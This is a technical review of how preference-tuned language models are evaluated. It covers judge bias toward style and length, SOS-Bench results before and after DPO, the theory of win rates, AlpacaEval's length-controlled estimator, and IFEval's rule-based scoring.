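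The 32B DPO model scores higher than Olmo 3.1 on AlpacaEval, but Olmo 3.1's average across all 17 scores is 4.6 points higher. Nearly 60% of that lead comes from just two scores, IFEval and IFBench. About 29% of the reinforcement learning prompts trained Olmo 3.1 on the kind of instructions these benchmarks check. Without the two benchmarks, the lead shrinks to 2.1 points, more than half of which comes from safety.

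## Judge scores and ground-truth tests before and after DPO

The Olmo 3 scores come from a single training recipe. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) made a similar before-and-after comparison in *Style Outweighs Substance*, using three SFT models built on Llama 3 8B. A judge rated all three higher after DPO, but their scores for world knowledge fell. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges prioritize style over factual accuracy and safety. The paired scores are good evidence of a gap between the judge and the tests, but this explanation for the gap is less certain.

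### SOS-Bench

Feuer and colleagues measured accuracy with SOS-Bench, which they assembled from 19 existing benchmarks with ground-truth answers. Its three categories represent honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, principles that Anthropic popularized.

| Category | Stands for | Questions | Largest benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Honesty | 22,550 | MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH |
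| Instruction following | Helpfulness | 740 | IFEval |
| Safety | Harmlessness | 129,090 | BBQ (social bias), SaladBench (harmful requests) |

The published margins of error match those we get by pooling all the questions in a category, so large benchmarks seem to count for more than small ones. If so, BBQ makes up 45% of the safety score and MMLU-Pro 53% of the knowledge score.

One safety benchmark, WMDP, tests hazardous knowledge and counts wrong answers as safe, so a model can raise its safety score by forgetting facts. WMDP makes up less than 3% of the safety questions, too few to affect the category score much.

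### Three models before and after DPO

The three SFT models were trained on different datasets: Tülu (330,000 examples), Magpie (450,000) and UltraChat (200,000). Feuer and colleagues used about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs for every DPO run. They used Arena-Hard for the judge's score, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
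| Tülu, SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tülu, DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie, SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat, SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| 95% margin of error | ±0.5 | ±3.5 | ±0.3 | up to ±4 |

World knowledge scores fell by 1.0 point for Tülu and 1.8 points for each of the other two models. These losses exceed the margin of error for a difference between two independent knowledge scores, which is about 0.7 points, so the choice of questions does not explain them. Instruction-following scores rose for two models and fell for the third, but no change exceeded 2 points, and the margin of error was about 5.

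Feuer and colleagues describe DPO's gains outside the judge's score as small and often not significant. An exception is Magpie's safety score, which rose by 5.0 points, nearly three times as much as its knowledge score fell. The UltraChat results are uncertain because two of the paper's tables disagree. The second table lists the DPO model's safety score as 46.8, which would turn its gain of 0.6 into a loss of 1.1, and the SFT model's Arena-Hard score as 4.4 instead of 9.2.

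Under the Bradley–Terry model, the Arena-Hard gains of 8.1 points for Tülu and 22.8 for Magpie both imply that the DPO model would beat its own SFT version in about 76% of direct comparisons. For UltraChat the figure is 61% or 78%, depending on which SFT score is right. The Tülu and Magpie gains differ in points because a win rate near zero moves less for the same improvement. For the same reason, it makes little sense to compare a 22.8-point change in win rate directly with a 1.8-point change in accuracy.

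The loss of knowledge may not extend to other models. Feuer and colleagues did not test larger models, and they mention an earlier study that found such losses only in small ones. Olmo 3 showed no such loss after DPO on MMLU or on obscure facts. Some of the measured loss could also come from answer format. When Feuer and colleagues put the prompts for one SFT model in the wrong chat format, its LiveBench average fell from 22.8 to 12.5. But LiveBench, a collection of regularly updated questions, makes up less than 4% of the knowledge category, so we cannot infer from this drop how much format affected the category as a whole.

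The choice of tuning method matters too. Feuer and colleagues compared DPO on UltraChat with four alternatives, including ORPO, which needs no reference model. The table uses the SFT and DPO figures from that comparison.

| UltraChat | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| ORPO | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| KTO | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
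| RDPO | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 13.6 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 | 15.7 |

Among the five preference-tuned models, a higher Arena-Hard score usually went with a lower knowledge score (rank correlation −0.9), though several of the differences are tiny. ORPO raised the Arena-Hard score without lowering the knowledge score, but its safety score dropped by 4.8 points. No method matched or beat SFT in every column.

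### Style and correctness in the judge's verdicts

To find out what drove the judge's verdicts, Feuer and colleagues rewrote its instructions so that it had to compare the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Across the models, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score for four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

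These correlations do not show that style caused the verdicts, because correctness also tracked the overall score closely and the criteria overlap. Feuer and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments to look for a few common influences behind the scores. The results imply a correlation of about 0.81 between style and correctness on individual judgments.

The judge may also have based its style score on its general impression of an answer. Its instructions defined good style as varied and conversational, without unnecessary lists or generic introductions. Yet the top-scoring model, Magpie after DPO, begins one published answer with "What a fantastic idea!" and continues almost entirely in lists.

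A second experiment gives better evidence of cause because Feuer and colleagues edited the answers directly. They changed one important fact in each of the Magpie DPO model's answers by hand. GPT-4o mini made the other edits, with instructions not to change the facts. They also used it as the judge to save money.

| Edit to every answer | Loss, as a share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain vocabulary | 8% |
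| One factual error | 13% |
| Shortening | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The original score with the standard judge was about 40%. Factual errors would lower it to 35%, shortening to 15%, and sarcasm to less than 2%.

However, some edits change much more of the answer than others. In one published example, a user asks about building a chatbot that answers questions from data files. The factual error reverses one line of a long answer, so that it recommends formatting the data inconsistently. The sarcastic version mocks the user throughout. Feuer and colleagues had told GPT-4o mini to be rude and try to annoy the reader. Since the judge's instructions called for a friendly tone, a large penalty for sarcasm was reasonable.

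Shortening probably removed useful content as well as padding. The editing instructions were to remove "helpful tips" and code comments along with stylistic flourishes. In the chatbot example, the step about choosing software libraries lost its suggestions for which to use. Completeness was one of the judge's criteria, so some of the 63% loss may have been deserved, although the judge was also told not to favor longer answers.

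The small penalty for factual errors is the most worrying result, because one wrong line can make an otherwise good answer harmful. Chen, Chen and colleagues similarly found that judges often miss small edits that change the meaning of a scientific claim. But Feuer and colleagues did not ask people to rate the edited answers, and people might have missed many of the errors too.

Judges don't reward every superficial sign of quality. When Feuer and colleagues added references to a model's answers to make them look authoritative, the model's score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary. In another test, they replaced Arena-Hard's questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of models hardly changed. They suspect the judge's scores depend little on subject knowledge, but the better models may also have been better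 on both sets of questions.

The problem also appears with newer judges, at least on some tasks. *Style over Substance*, a 2026 study of conversations among several people, tested judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash. Their agreement with human judgments was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.11 to 0.17 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The study attributes the low agreement to judges classifying style instead of evaluating the conversation.

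Rating each quality separately may help. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025), a different study with almost the same title, found that this improved model judges' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations. The difficulty of separating style from accuracy is therefore not limited to models.

### Correlations across eight models

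Feuer and colleagues also compared how four benchmarks scored eight leading models. LiveBench and HELM use questions with known answers, Arena-Hard uses a judge, and Chatbot Arena uses people's votes. The 95% intervals below come from applying Fisher's approximation to the published correlations.

| Benchmarks | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
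| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

The pattern fits the claim that preference benchmarks and ground-truth benchmarks measure different things, but eight models are too few to establish it. The intervals are so wide that the difference between 0.40 and 0.81 may be due to chance. Feuer and colleagues write in their abstract that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures. That claim is stronger than this table supports, since all six estimates are positive. Choosing only leading models also tends to lower correlations, because their scores lie close together.

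Human votes correlated with the ground-truth benchmarks at only 0.65 and 0.68. Some of the gap between judge scores and test results may therefore come from a difference between what people prefer and what tests measure, which would remain even if the judge predicted people's votes perfectly.

Another weakness is that the paper uses world knowledge to measure honesty. Feuer and colleagues argue that a model can't tell the truth without knowing it. But a model can know the truth and still give a false answer, and a model that admits it doesn't know is honest but gets no credit on an exam. The tests show that the models became less accurate after DPO, but not that they became less honest.

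Arena-Hard is also the only judge benchmark in the experiments. Feuer and colleagues warn against assuming that all judge benchmarks have the same biases.

Feuer and colleagues also weakened one of their main claims before publication. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that SFT, "and not the PO [preference optimization] stage", had the greatest impact on alignment. In the abstract published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, they wrote only that SFT has a large impact.

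The weaker claim fits the evidence better. DPO started from models that SFT had already improved, and all the DPO runs used the same preference dataset, much smaller than the SFT datasets. Feuer and colleagues also found that models trained on specialized data did poorly even in their own field. Replete Coder, with 2.8 million examples, scored 5.3 on coding, compared with 18.6 for Bagel, a general-purpose model with 4 million. But they list Bagel as using both SFT and preference tuning, so its lead can't be credited to SFT alone.

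### The case for win rate as the only evaluation

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) defend win rates by proving that a form of win rate is the only score for a model that respects both the preferences in a dataset and how often each answer occurs.

The proof uses two requirements for a model's score. The first, preference-consistency, applies when there is one prompt $x$, the model always answers $y$, and the baseline always answers $y_0$. The score must then increase with $P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)$, the probability that $y$ is preferred to $y_0$. The second, prevalence-consistency, applies to mixtures. If a model acts like model A 70% of the time and like model B 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times A's score plus 0.3 times B's. The same weighting must apply to mixtures of prompts and of baselines.

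Any set of prompts and any distribution of answers is a mixture of these simplest cases, so the two requirements together determine the score:

$$W_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $\pi_0$ is the baseline, and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. Setting $h(p) = p$ gives the ordinary win rate. If $h$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the score is the average reward of $\pi$ minus that of $\pi_0$.

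The choice of $h$ can change which model wins. Suppose every answer from model A has a 60% chance of beating the baseline, while half of model B's answers have a 95% chance and the other half 20%. A has the higher ordinary win rate (60% to 57.5%), but B has the higher average log-odds (0.78 to 0.41) because log-odds give more weight to near-certain wins. The theorem therefore does not settle every comparison of two models, even when everyone agrees on the preferences.

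The mixture requirement also excludes some useful measures. Pass@k fails it because the chance of at least one success in several attempts is not a simple average. A safety standard also fails it if it rejects any model that can give a certain dangerous answer, however rarely.

Zhang and Ranganath limit their claim to evaluations that use only preference data. A ground-truth test adds outside information, such as the fact that 7 plus 2 is 9, so their theorem doesn't count against SOS-Bench. Someone who cares about correct answers as well as preferred ones can use both kinds of evaluation.

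The theorem covers a model judge only as a measure of that judge's own preferences. Zhang and Ranganath let the evaluator choose the source of the preferences, which can be a language model. For the result to measure people's preferences, the judge's probabilities must increase with people's across all pairs of answers. A judge fails this condition if it prefers a friendly answer with an error to a curt, correct one while people prefer the reverse. Checking for such disagreements requires human labels. Correcting verdicts for answer length also departs from the formula, because the corrected score no longer depends only on how likely each answer is to win.

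The theory also gives a reason to expect SFT to have lower win rates than preference tuning. Suppose a model writes pairs of answers and then learns by SFT to imitate the preferred ones. If training succeeds perfectly, its win rate against its former self is

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2V$$

$V$ is the variance, within each prompt, of an answer's chance of beating another random answer from the original model, averaged over prompts. If all the answers are equally good, $V$ is zero and SFT gains nothing. If many different answers form a strict ranking, $V$ is 1/12 and the win rate is 67%. The exact solution of the DPO objective can exceed a 67% win rate as the penalty for leaving the reference model weakens.

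Zhang and Ranganath trained a judge model, relabeled all the preference pairs with it, and then used it to measure the win rates of tuned 2.8B models, so the judge was correct by definition. As with the sentiment classifier for film reviews, these scores measure only how well each method optimized a known target.

Even in this setting, PPO fell well short of the win rate theory predicted. Replacing the reward model with the judge's exact preferences did not help. On HH-RLHF, PPO's best win rate across four penalty strengths was 70.5% with the reward model and 55.1% with the exact preferences. Zhang and Ranganath attribute the shortfall to optimization difficulties.

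### Choosing a checkpoint

Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, and advise against using loss to choose between DPO checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Choosing by win rate instead can reduce accuracy on tests.

*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* reports test accuracy and judged win rate for DPO and MMPO over five passes through the data, with three values of $\beta$. Accuracy is the average over ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. The win rate is against the SFT model from which tuning started, corrected for length and averaged over two judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

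| DPO | Highest accuracy | Win rate at that checkpoint | Highest win rate | Accuracy at that checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 33.1% | 6.2% | 16.3% | 32.8% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 36.6% | 57.1% | 71.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.7% | 46.6% | 51.5% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.2% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 57.4% |

No DPO or MMPO model reached its highest accuracy and its highest win rate at the same checkpoint. This alone is weak evidence that the two measures conflict, because with 15 checkpoints, small random differences can easily make them peak at different ones.

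For the 1B DPO model, choosing the checkpoint with the highest win rate instead of the most accurate one gains 4.9 points of win rate and loses 3.9 points of accuracy. MMPO has a similar trade-off at this size, gaining 3.3 points and losing 2.8. For the 8B DPO model, the most accurate checkpoint is the better choice because its win rate is only half a point below the highest, well within sampling error.

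Choosing checkpoints by accuracy on held-out preference pairs would not have found the best ones either. Accuracy was highest with a $\beta$ of 0.01 for every model, but with that setting, the 1B DPO model's win rate fell from about 45% to 12% during training.

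## AlpacaEval and the correction for answer length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark for chat models, and many papers on preference tuning, including several discussed above, report its win rates. The current version, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 prompts. The tested model answers each prompt, and a judge compares its answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Judges tend to favor long answers, and preference tuning tends to lengthen answers, so papers often report a length-controlled win rate as well as the raw one.

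### Prompts, baseline and judge

Researchers first built AlpacaEval to help develop Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Its prompts come from five older test sets and range from everyday questions to writing tasks. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and also serves as the judge. The judge receives the two answers in random order and returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

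The original developers didn't correct for length because people in their data had a preference for longer answers similar to the judge's. Then AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that models could exploit the judge's bias far more than they probably could have exploited people's. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

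Length bias also affects tuning, because reward models share it. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4 Turbo. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. A model tuned against such a reward learns to write longer answers, which a judge with the same bias then scores higher.

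### The length-controlled estimator

Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They estimate it with a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts. For prompt $x$, the regression predicts that the tested model wins with probability

$$q_x = \sigma\Big(\mu + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta_x}{s} + \psi\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term, $\mu$, is the model's advantage over the baseline. In the second, $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences, and $\phi$ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The function $\tanh$ levels off at −1 and 1, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, extra length barely changes the term. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and $\psi$ is how strongly that difficulty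 affects this comparison.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit a regression to all the models on the leaderboard together to estimate the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each prompt.
2. Keep those values fixed and fit $\mu$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ to the tested model's verdicts alone, so that adding a new model doesn't change older scores.
3. Set the length difference to zero and average the predictions over the $n$ prompts:

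$$W_{\text{LC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \sigma(\mu + \psi\gamma_x)$$

The result behaves like an ordinary win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if A scores 60% against B, then B scores 40% against A.

Here is an invented example in which all prompts are equally difficult, so the third term drops out. The model's answer is 600 characters longer than the baseline's on 75% of prompts and 600 characters shorter on the rest. The judge prefers it 60% of the time when it is longer and 35% when it is shorter, which gives a raw win rate of 53.75%. The standard deviation of the length differences is about 520 characters, and $\tanh(600/520)$ is 0.82. In log-odds, 60% is 0.41 and 35% is −0.62, so

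$$\mu + 0.82\phi = 0.41, \qquad \mu - 0.82\phi = -0.62$$

The solution is $\mu = -0.11$ and $\phi = 0.63$. The length-controlled win rate is $\sigma(-0.11)$, or 47%. The model is ahead of the baseline on raw win rate but slightly behind when answer lengths are equal.

The same regression shows how length can affect a comparison of tuning methods. Suppose the judge's preference $\phi$ is the same for an SFT model and its DPO version, and prompt difficulty affects both equally. With $\ell$ for the value of the $\tanh$ function, their log-odds of beating the baseline on a prompt differ by

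$$(\mu_{\text{DPO}} - \mu_{\text{SFT}}) + \phi\,(\ell_{\text{DPO}} - \ell_{\text{SFT}})$$

The second part is the judge's preference for length multiplied by the amount that tuning lengthened the answer. It disappears if either is zero.

### What the correction changed

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models for concise or verbose answers. If these instructions change a model's score a lot, the metric is easy to game.

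| Model | Win rate | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to be verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Raw | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| | Length-controlled | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
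| | Length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

They measure gameability by the normalized standard deviation of a model's three scores. The correction reduced it from 25% to 10% (one of the paper's tables gives the first figure as 26%). But the older GPT-4 still scored 12 points higher with the verbose instruction than with the concise one, a gap far larger than PPO's 3.4-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar result for a tuned Llama 3 8B model, whose length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to write.

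The correction also created a new way to cheat. If a developer cuts a model's bad answers down to a few characters, the model's losses coincide with short answers, and the regression attributes the losses to length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers produced a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a penalty on large values of $\phi$, which lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. Length control does not prevent other kinds of manipulation, and a constant, uninformative reply has reached a high win rate on AlpacaEval.

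On the leaderboard, the correction mostly helped proprietary models, which wrote shorter answers. A Mistral model tuned with DPO, whose entry used the best of 16 answers to each prompt, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for the June 2023 GPT-4. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, while GPT-4's averaged 1,140. After the correction, their win rates were almost equal, at 30.0% and 30.2%.

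Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with those from Chatbot Arena's human votes. With length control, the rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the evidence that length control helped is suggestive but not conclusive. Some secondary sources give a different starting figure, such as the 0.93 in *RainbowPO* (2024), which summarizes the project's code repository.

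### When a model's answers are always longer

The regression can separate quality from length only if the model's answers are sometimes close to the baseline's in length, or sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. Statisticians call this kind of requirement positivity. Suppose a model's answers are so much longer than the baseline's on every prompt that the $\tanh$ function is always near 1. If the model wins 60% of the time, we can infer only that $\mu + \phi$ is about 0.41. The model may be better than the baseline, with length having no effect ($\mu = 0.41$, a length-controlled win rate of 60%), or slightly worse, with length raising its win rate substantially ($\mu = -0.11$, a length-controlled win rate of 47%). The penalty on $\phi$ pushes the estimate toward the higher figure, so the correction is likely to be too small for models whose answers are consistently much longer than the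 baseline's.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, raise this objection and note that AlpacaEval doesn't check the requirement. They doubt one of their own results. They tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on four preference datasets, using DPO, SFT on the preferred answers alone, and other methods. They also measured accuracy on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows changes from the starting model. The MixEval-Hard figures are for the best checkpoint, and the AlpacaEval figures are averages over the two best checkpoints on MixEval-Hard.

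| Preferred answer in each pair | Method | Length-controlled win rate | Length (characters) | MixEval-Hard, June | MixEval-Hard, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better of two answers by other models | SFT | −22.3 | +12,669 | −2.0 | +2.9 |
| | DPO | +2.9 | −158 | +1.1 | +4.3 |
| The better of two answers by the model itself | SFT | +1.3 | +156 | +0.7 | +4.2 |
| | DPO | +5.0 | +341 | +4.0 | +5.2 |
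| GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of the model's answer | SFT | −0.5 | +6,108 | +0.7 | +2.7 |
| | DPO | +2.7 | +966 | +0.6 | +5.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | SFT | +7.0 | +1,883 | +2.5 | +5.1 |
| | DPO | −2.9 | +597 | −5.0 | −3.1 |

SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's own answers produced the largest gain in win rate in the table, but this result is suspect. The model's answers became almost 1,900 characters longer, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues consider the gain too large for its MixEval-Hard scores. The case is uncertain because the model's gain on the August questions is close to the best in the table. Prompting it for shorter answers would show whether it still does well at the baseline's length.

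Even so, the length-controlled win rate and MixEval-Hard agree on whether SFT or DPO worked better in seven of the eight comparisons (four datasets by two sets of questions). In the eighth, the MixEval-Hard scores differ by only 0.1 points. Choosing the checkpoints by their MixEval-Hard scores may have made agreement more likely.

### Length as content

Longer answers can be better because they contain more. A complete list of a drug's side effects is longer than a partial one, and a correction that removes the benefit of length may also remove credit for the side effects that the partial list omits. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers had the same length.

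Hu and colleagues argue that judges reward long answers mainly for the information in them. The judge preferred GPT-4 Turbo's original answers to versions that repeated the same text three times, and it also rejected long answers full of unrelated details. Hu and colleagues then had people repeat some of the judge's comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers and ones it wrote under special instructions, including an "enhanced" instruction that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

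A second set of comparisons matched each tested answer with a baseline answer in the same length range. GPT-4 wrote the baseline answers in five ranges, from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words. Each column of the table gives the win rate of the answers written under special instructions.

| Instruction | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths |
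|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The raw win rate was within about 5 points of people's choices each time, while the length-controlled win rate was off by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. However, it is fairer to compare the length-controlled rate with people's choices when the answers have the same length, since it isn't meant to predict their choices between the answers as written. Its errors then fall to about 6, 2 and 10 points.

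The 10-point error is still serious. People preferred the enhanced answers even at matched lengths, but those answers scored the same as the ordinary ones on the length-controlled win rate. The correction seems to have removed a real improvement along with the length bias. Part of the gap could also come from the matched baselines, since GPT-4 may pad an answer when told to write 800 words.

### SFT and DPO at matched lengths

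Hu and colleagues used the same matched baselines to test the SFT and DPO versions of Tülu 2 at three sizes.

| Model | Average length (words) | Raw win rate | Win rate at matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 204 | 3.60% | 5.84% |
| 7B, DPO | 283 | 8.33% | 9.04% |
| 13B, SFT | 193 | 4.35% | 8.07% |
| 13B, DPO | 277 | 10.82% | 13.17% |
| 70B, SFT | 184 | 7.34% | 10.94% |
| 70B, DPO | 267 | 15.67% | 17.90% |

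DPO made the answers about 40% longer and raised the win rate at all three model sizes. The usual baseline answers average 363 words, longer than those of either the SFT or the DPO models, so matching the lengths raised the win rates of both. It raised those of the SFT models more, which reduced DPO's gains from 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points to 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0.

Matching the lengths removes 47%, 44% and 33% of DPO's gain when measured in log-odds, a fairer scale for such low win rates. The remaining gain suggests that DPO improved the answers in ways other than length. All three estimates show a reduction, but none is clearly larger than sampling error on its own.

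The two ways of handling length give different scores. For the 70B DPO model, *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) lists a length-controlled win rate of 22.1%, about 4 points above Hu and colleagues' figure at matched lengths. Some of the difference arises because Liu, Liu and Cohan's raw figure is also 1.4 points higher.

### What a correlation with Chatbot Arena can establish

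The correlation of 0.98 is the main published evidence that the length-controlled win rate reflects human preferences. It was calculated across models from many developers, ranging from Alpaca-era chatbots to GPT-4 Turbo. But a paper on a tuning method usually compares two or three versions of one model, whose win rates may differ by only a few points.

Even a very high rank correlation allows many mistakes between close competitors. With $d_i$ for the difference between model $i$'s positions in two rankings of $n$ models, the rank correlation is

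$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose a benchmark ranks 38 models but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. Every $d_i$ is 1, and the correlation is still 0.996, even though the benchmark has reversed 19 comparisons between neighbors. Those comparisons are the ones most like a comparison of tuning methods.

Versions of one model can also differ in a trait that the judge is biased toward. If DPO lengthens answers and SFT doesn't, the judge's error mostly favors the DPO version, whereas on a leaderboard length is only one of many differences between the models. Direct evidence requires people to compare the tuned versions, as the volunteers did for the DPO paper.

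Chatbot Arena is imperfect too. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" because visitors may respond more to surface features than to qualities that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy. The Arena also publishes a style-controlled ranking, which adjusts the votes for presentation features such as length.

### Lower correlations in 2025

Liu and colleagues compared several benchmarks with the Arena's rankings of 23 models from April 2025 to test their own benchmark, AlignEval, which scores a model on how well it judges other models' answers. The model chooses between the answers in 2,671 pairs that GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet has already labeled, and its score depends on how well its choices match the labels. They took this approach because they found that models that judge well also tend to write good answers. AlignEval is also cheaper than AlpacaEval, which costs about $10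 per model, because testing a new model requires no calls to a judge.

They also averaged each model's rank on a benchmark with its rank on the rule-based IFEval. The table gives rank correlations with the Arena.

| Benchmark | Style-controlled ranking | With IFEval | Ordinary ranking | With IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.761 | 0.891 | 0.839 | 0.916 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 | 0.815 | 0.950 |
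| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o labels | 0.856 | 0.946 | 0.847 | 0.922 |
| AlignEval, Claude labels | 0.885 | 0.946 | 0.848 | 0.916 |
| IFEval alone | 0.919 | – | 0.893 | – |

The length-controlled win rate has a correlation of 0.815 with the Arena's ordinary ranking, down from 0.98 at release. With 23 models, Fisher's approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.92, so the drop is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of models. The length-controlled win rate also no longer correlates better with the ranking than the raw win rate does. In one case, length control reversed a correct order. The raw win rate places Llama 3.1 405B above Gemma 2 9B, by 33.6% to 29.1%, but the length-controlled one places Gemma first, by 44.9% to 39.2%. The Arena's style-controlled ranking has Llama in 22nd place and Gemma in 74th.

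Liu and colleagues think the correlations fell because the newer models are stronger and harder to tell apart. The prompts probably matter too. Arena-Hard uses the same version of GPT-4 Turbo as its judge but has harder technical questions, and its correlation fell much less.

Adding IFEval to the length-controlled win rate raises the correlation to 0.925 with the style-controlled ranking and 0.950 with the ordinary one. IFEval alone reaches 0.919 with the style-controlled ranking, so the length-controlled win rate adds little there, and adding the raw win rate to IFEval instead lowers the correlation. The length-controlled win rate adds more with the ordinary ranking, where IFEval alone reaches 0.893.

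IFEval's high correlation has the same limitation that AlpacaEval's had in 2024. Stronger models tend to follow formatting rules better and to win more votes, but tuning a particular model to follow such rules won't necessarily win it more votes.

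## Instruction-following rules as a score and as a training target

IFEval ranks models from different developers in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena's style-controlled votes, and it does so without a judge. Its checks take so little compute that developers also use similar checks as a reward in training. After such training, a high score is weaker evidence that a model answers requests well.

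### How IFEval scores an answer

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) listed 25 kinds of constraint that a short program can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Each of their 541 prompts combines a task with one or more of these constraints.

Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. If an email has to end with a certain sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, it fails because of the added asterisks. Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of the answer $y$, with and without its first line, its last line and its bold or italic marks. It accepts the answer if any version meets the constraint $c$:

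$$v_{\text{loose}}(y,c) = \max_{t=1,\dots,8} v\big(T_t(y),\,c\big)$$

Here $T_t$ produces the $t$-th version, and $v$ is 1 if that version passes the program's check for the constraint and 0 otherwise. Loose scoring can also produce errors. For example, an answer two words over its limit passes if its last line is "Hope it helps.", because removing that line brings the answer under the limit.

Constraint-level accuracy is the share of constraints that the model meets. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it meets every constraint, so it is usually lower. If a model independently met each constraint 84% of the time, it would pass 59% of prompts with three constraints. In 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of constraints and passed 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring, compared with 85.4% and 79.3% under loose scoring.

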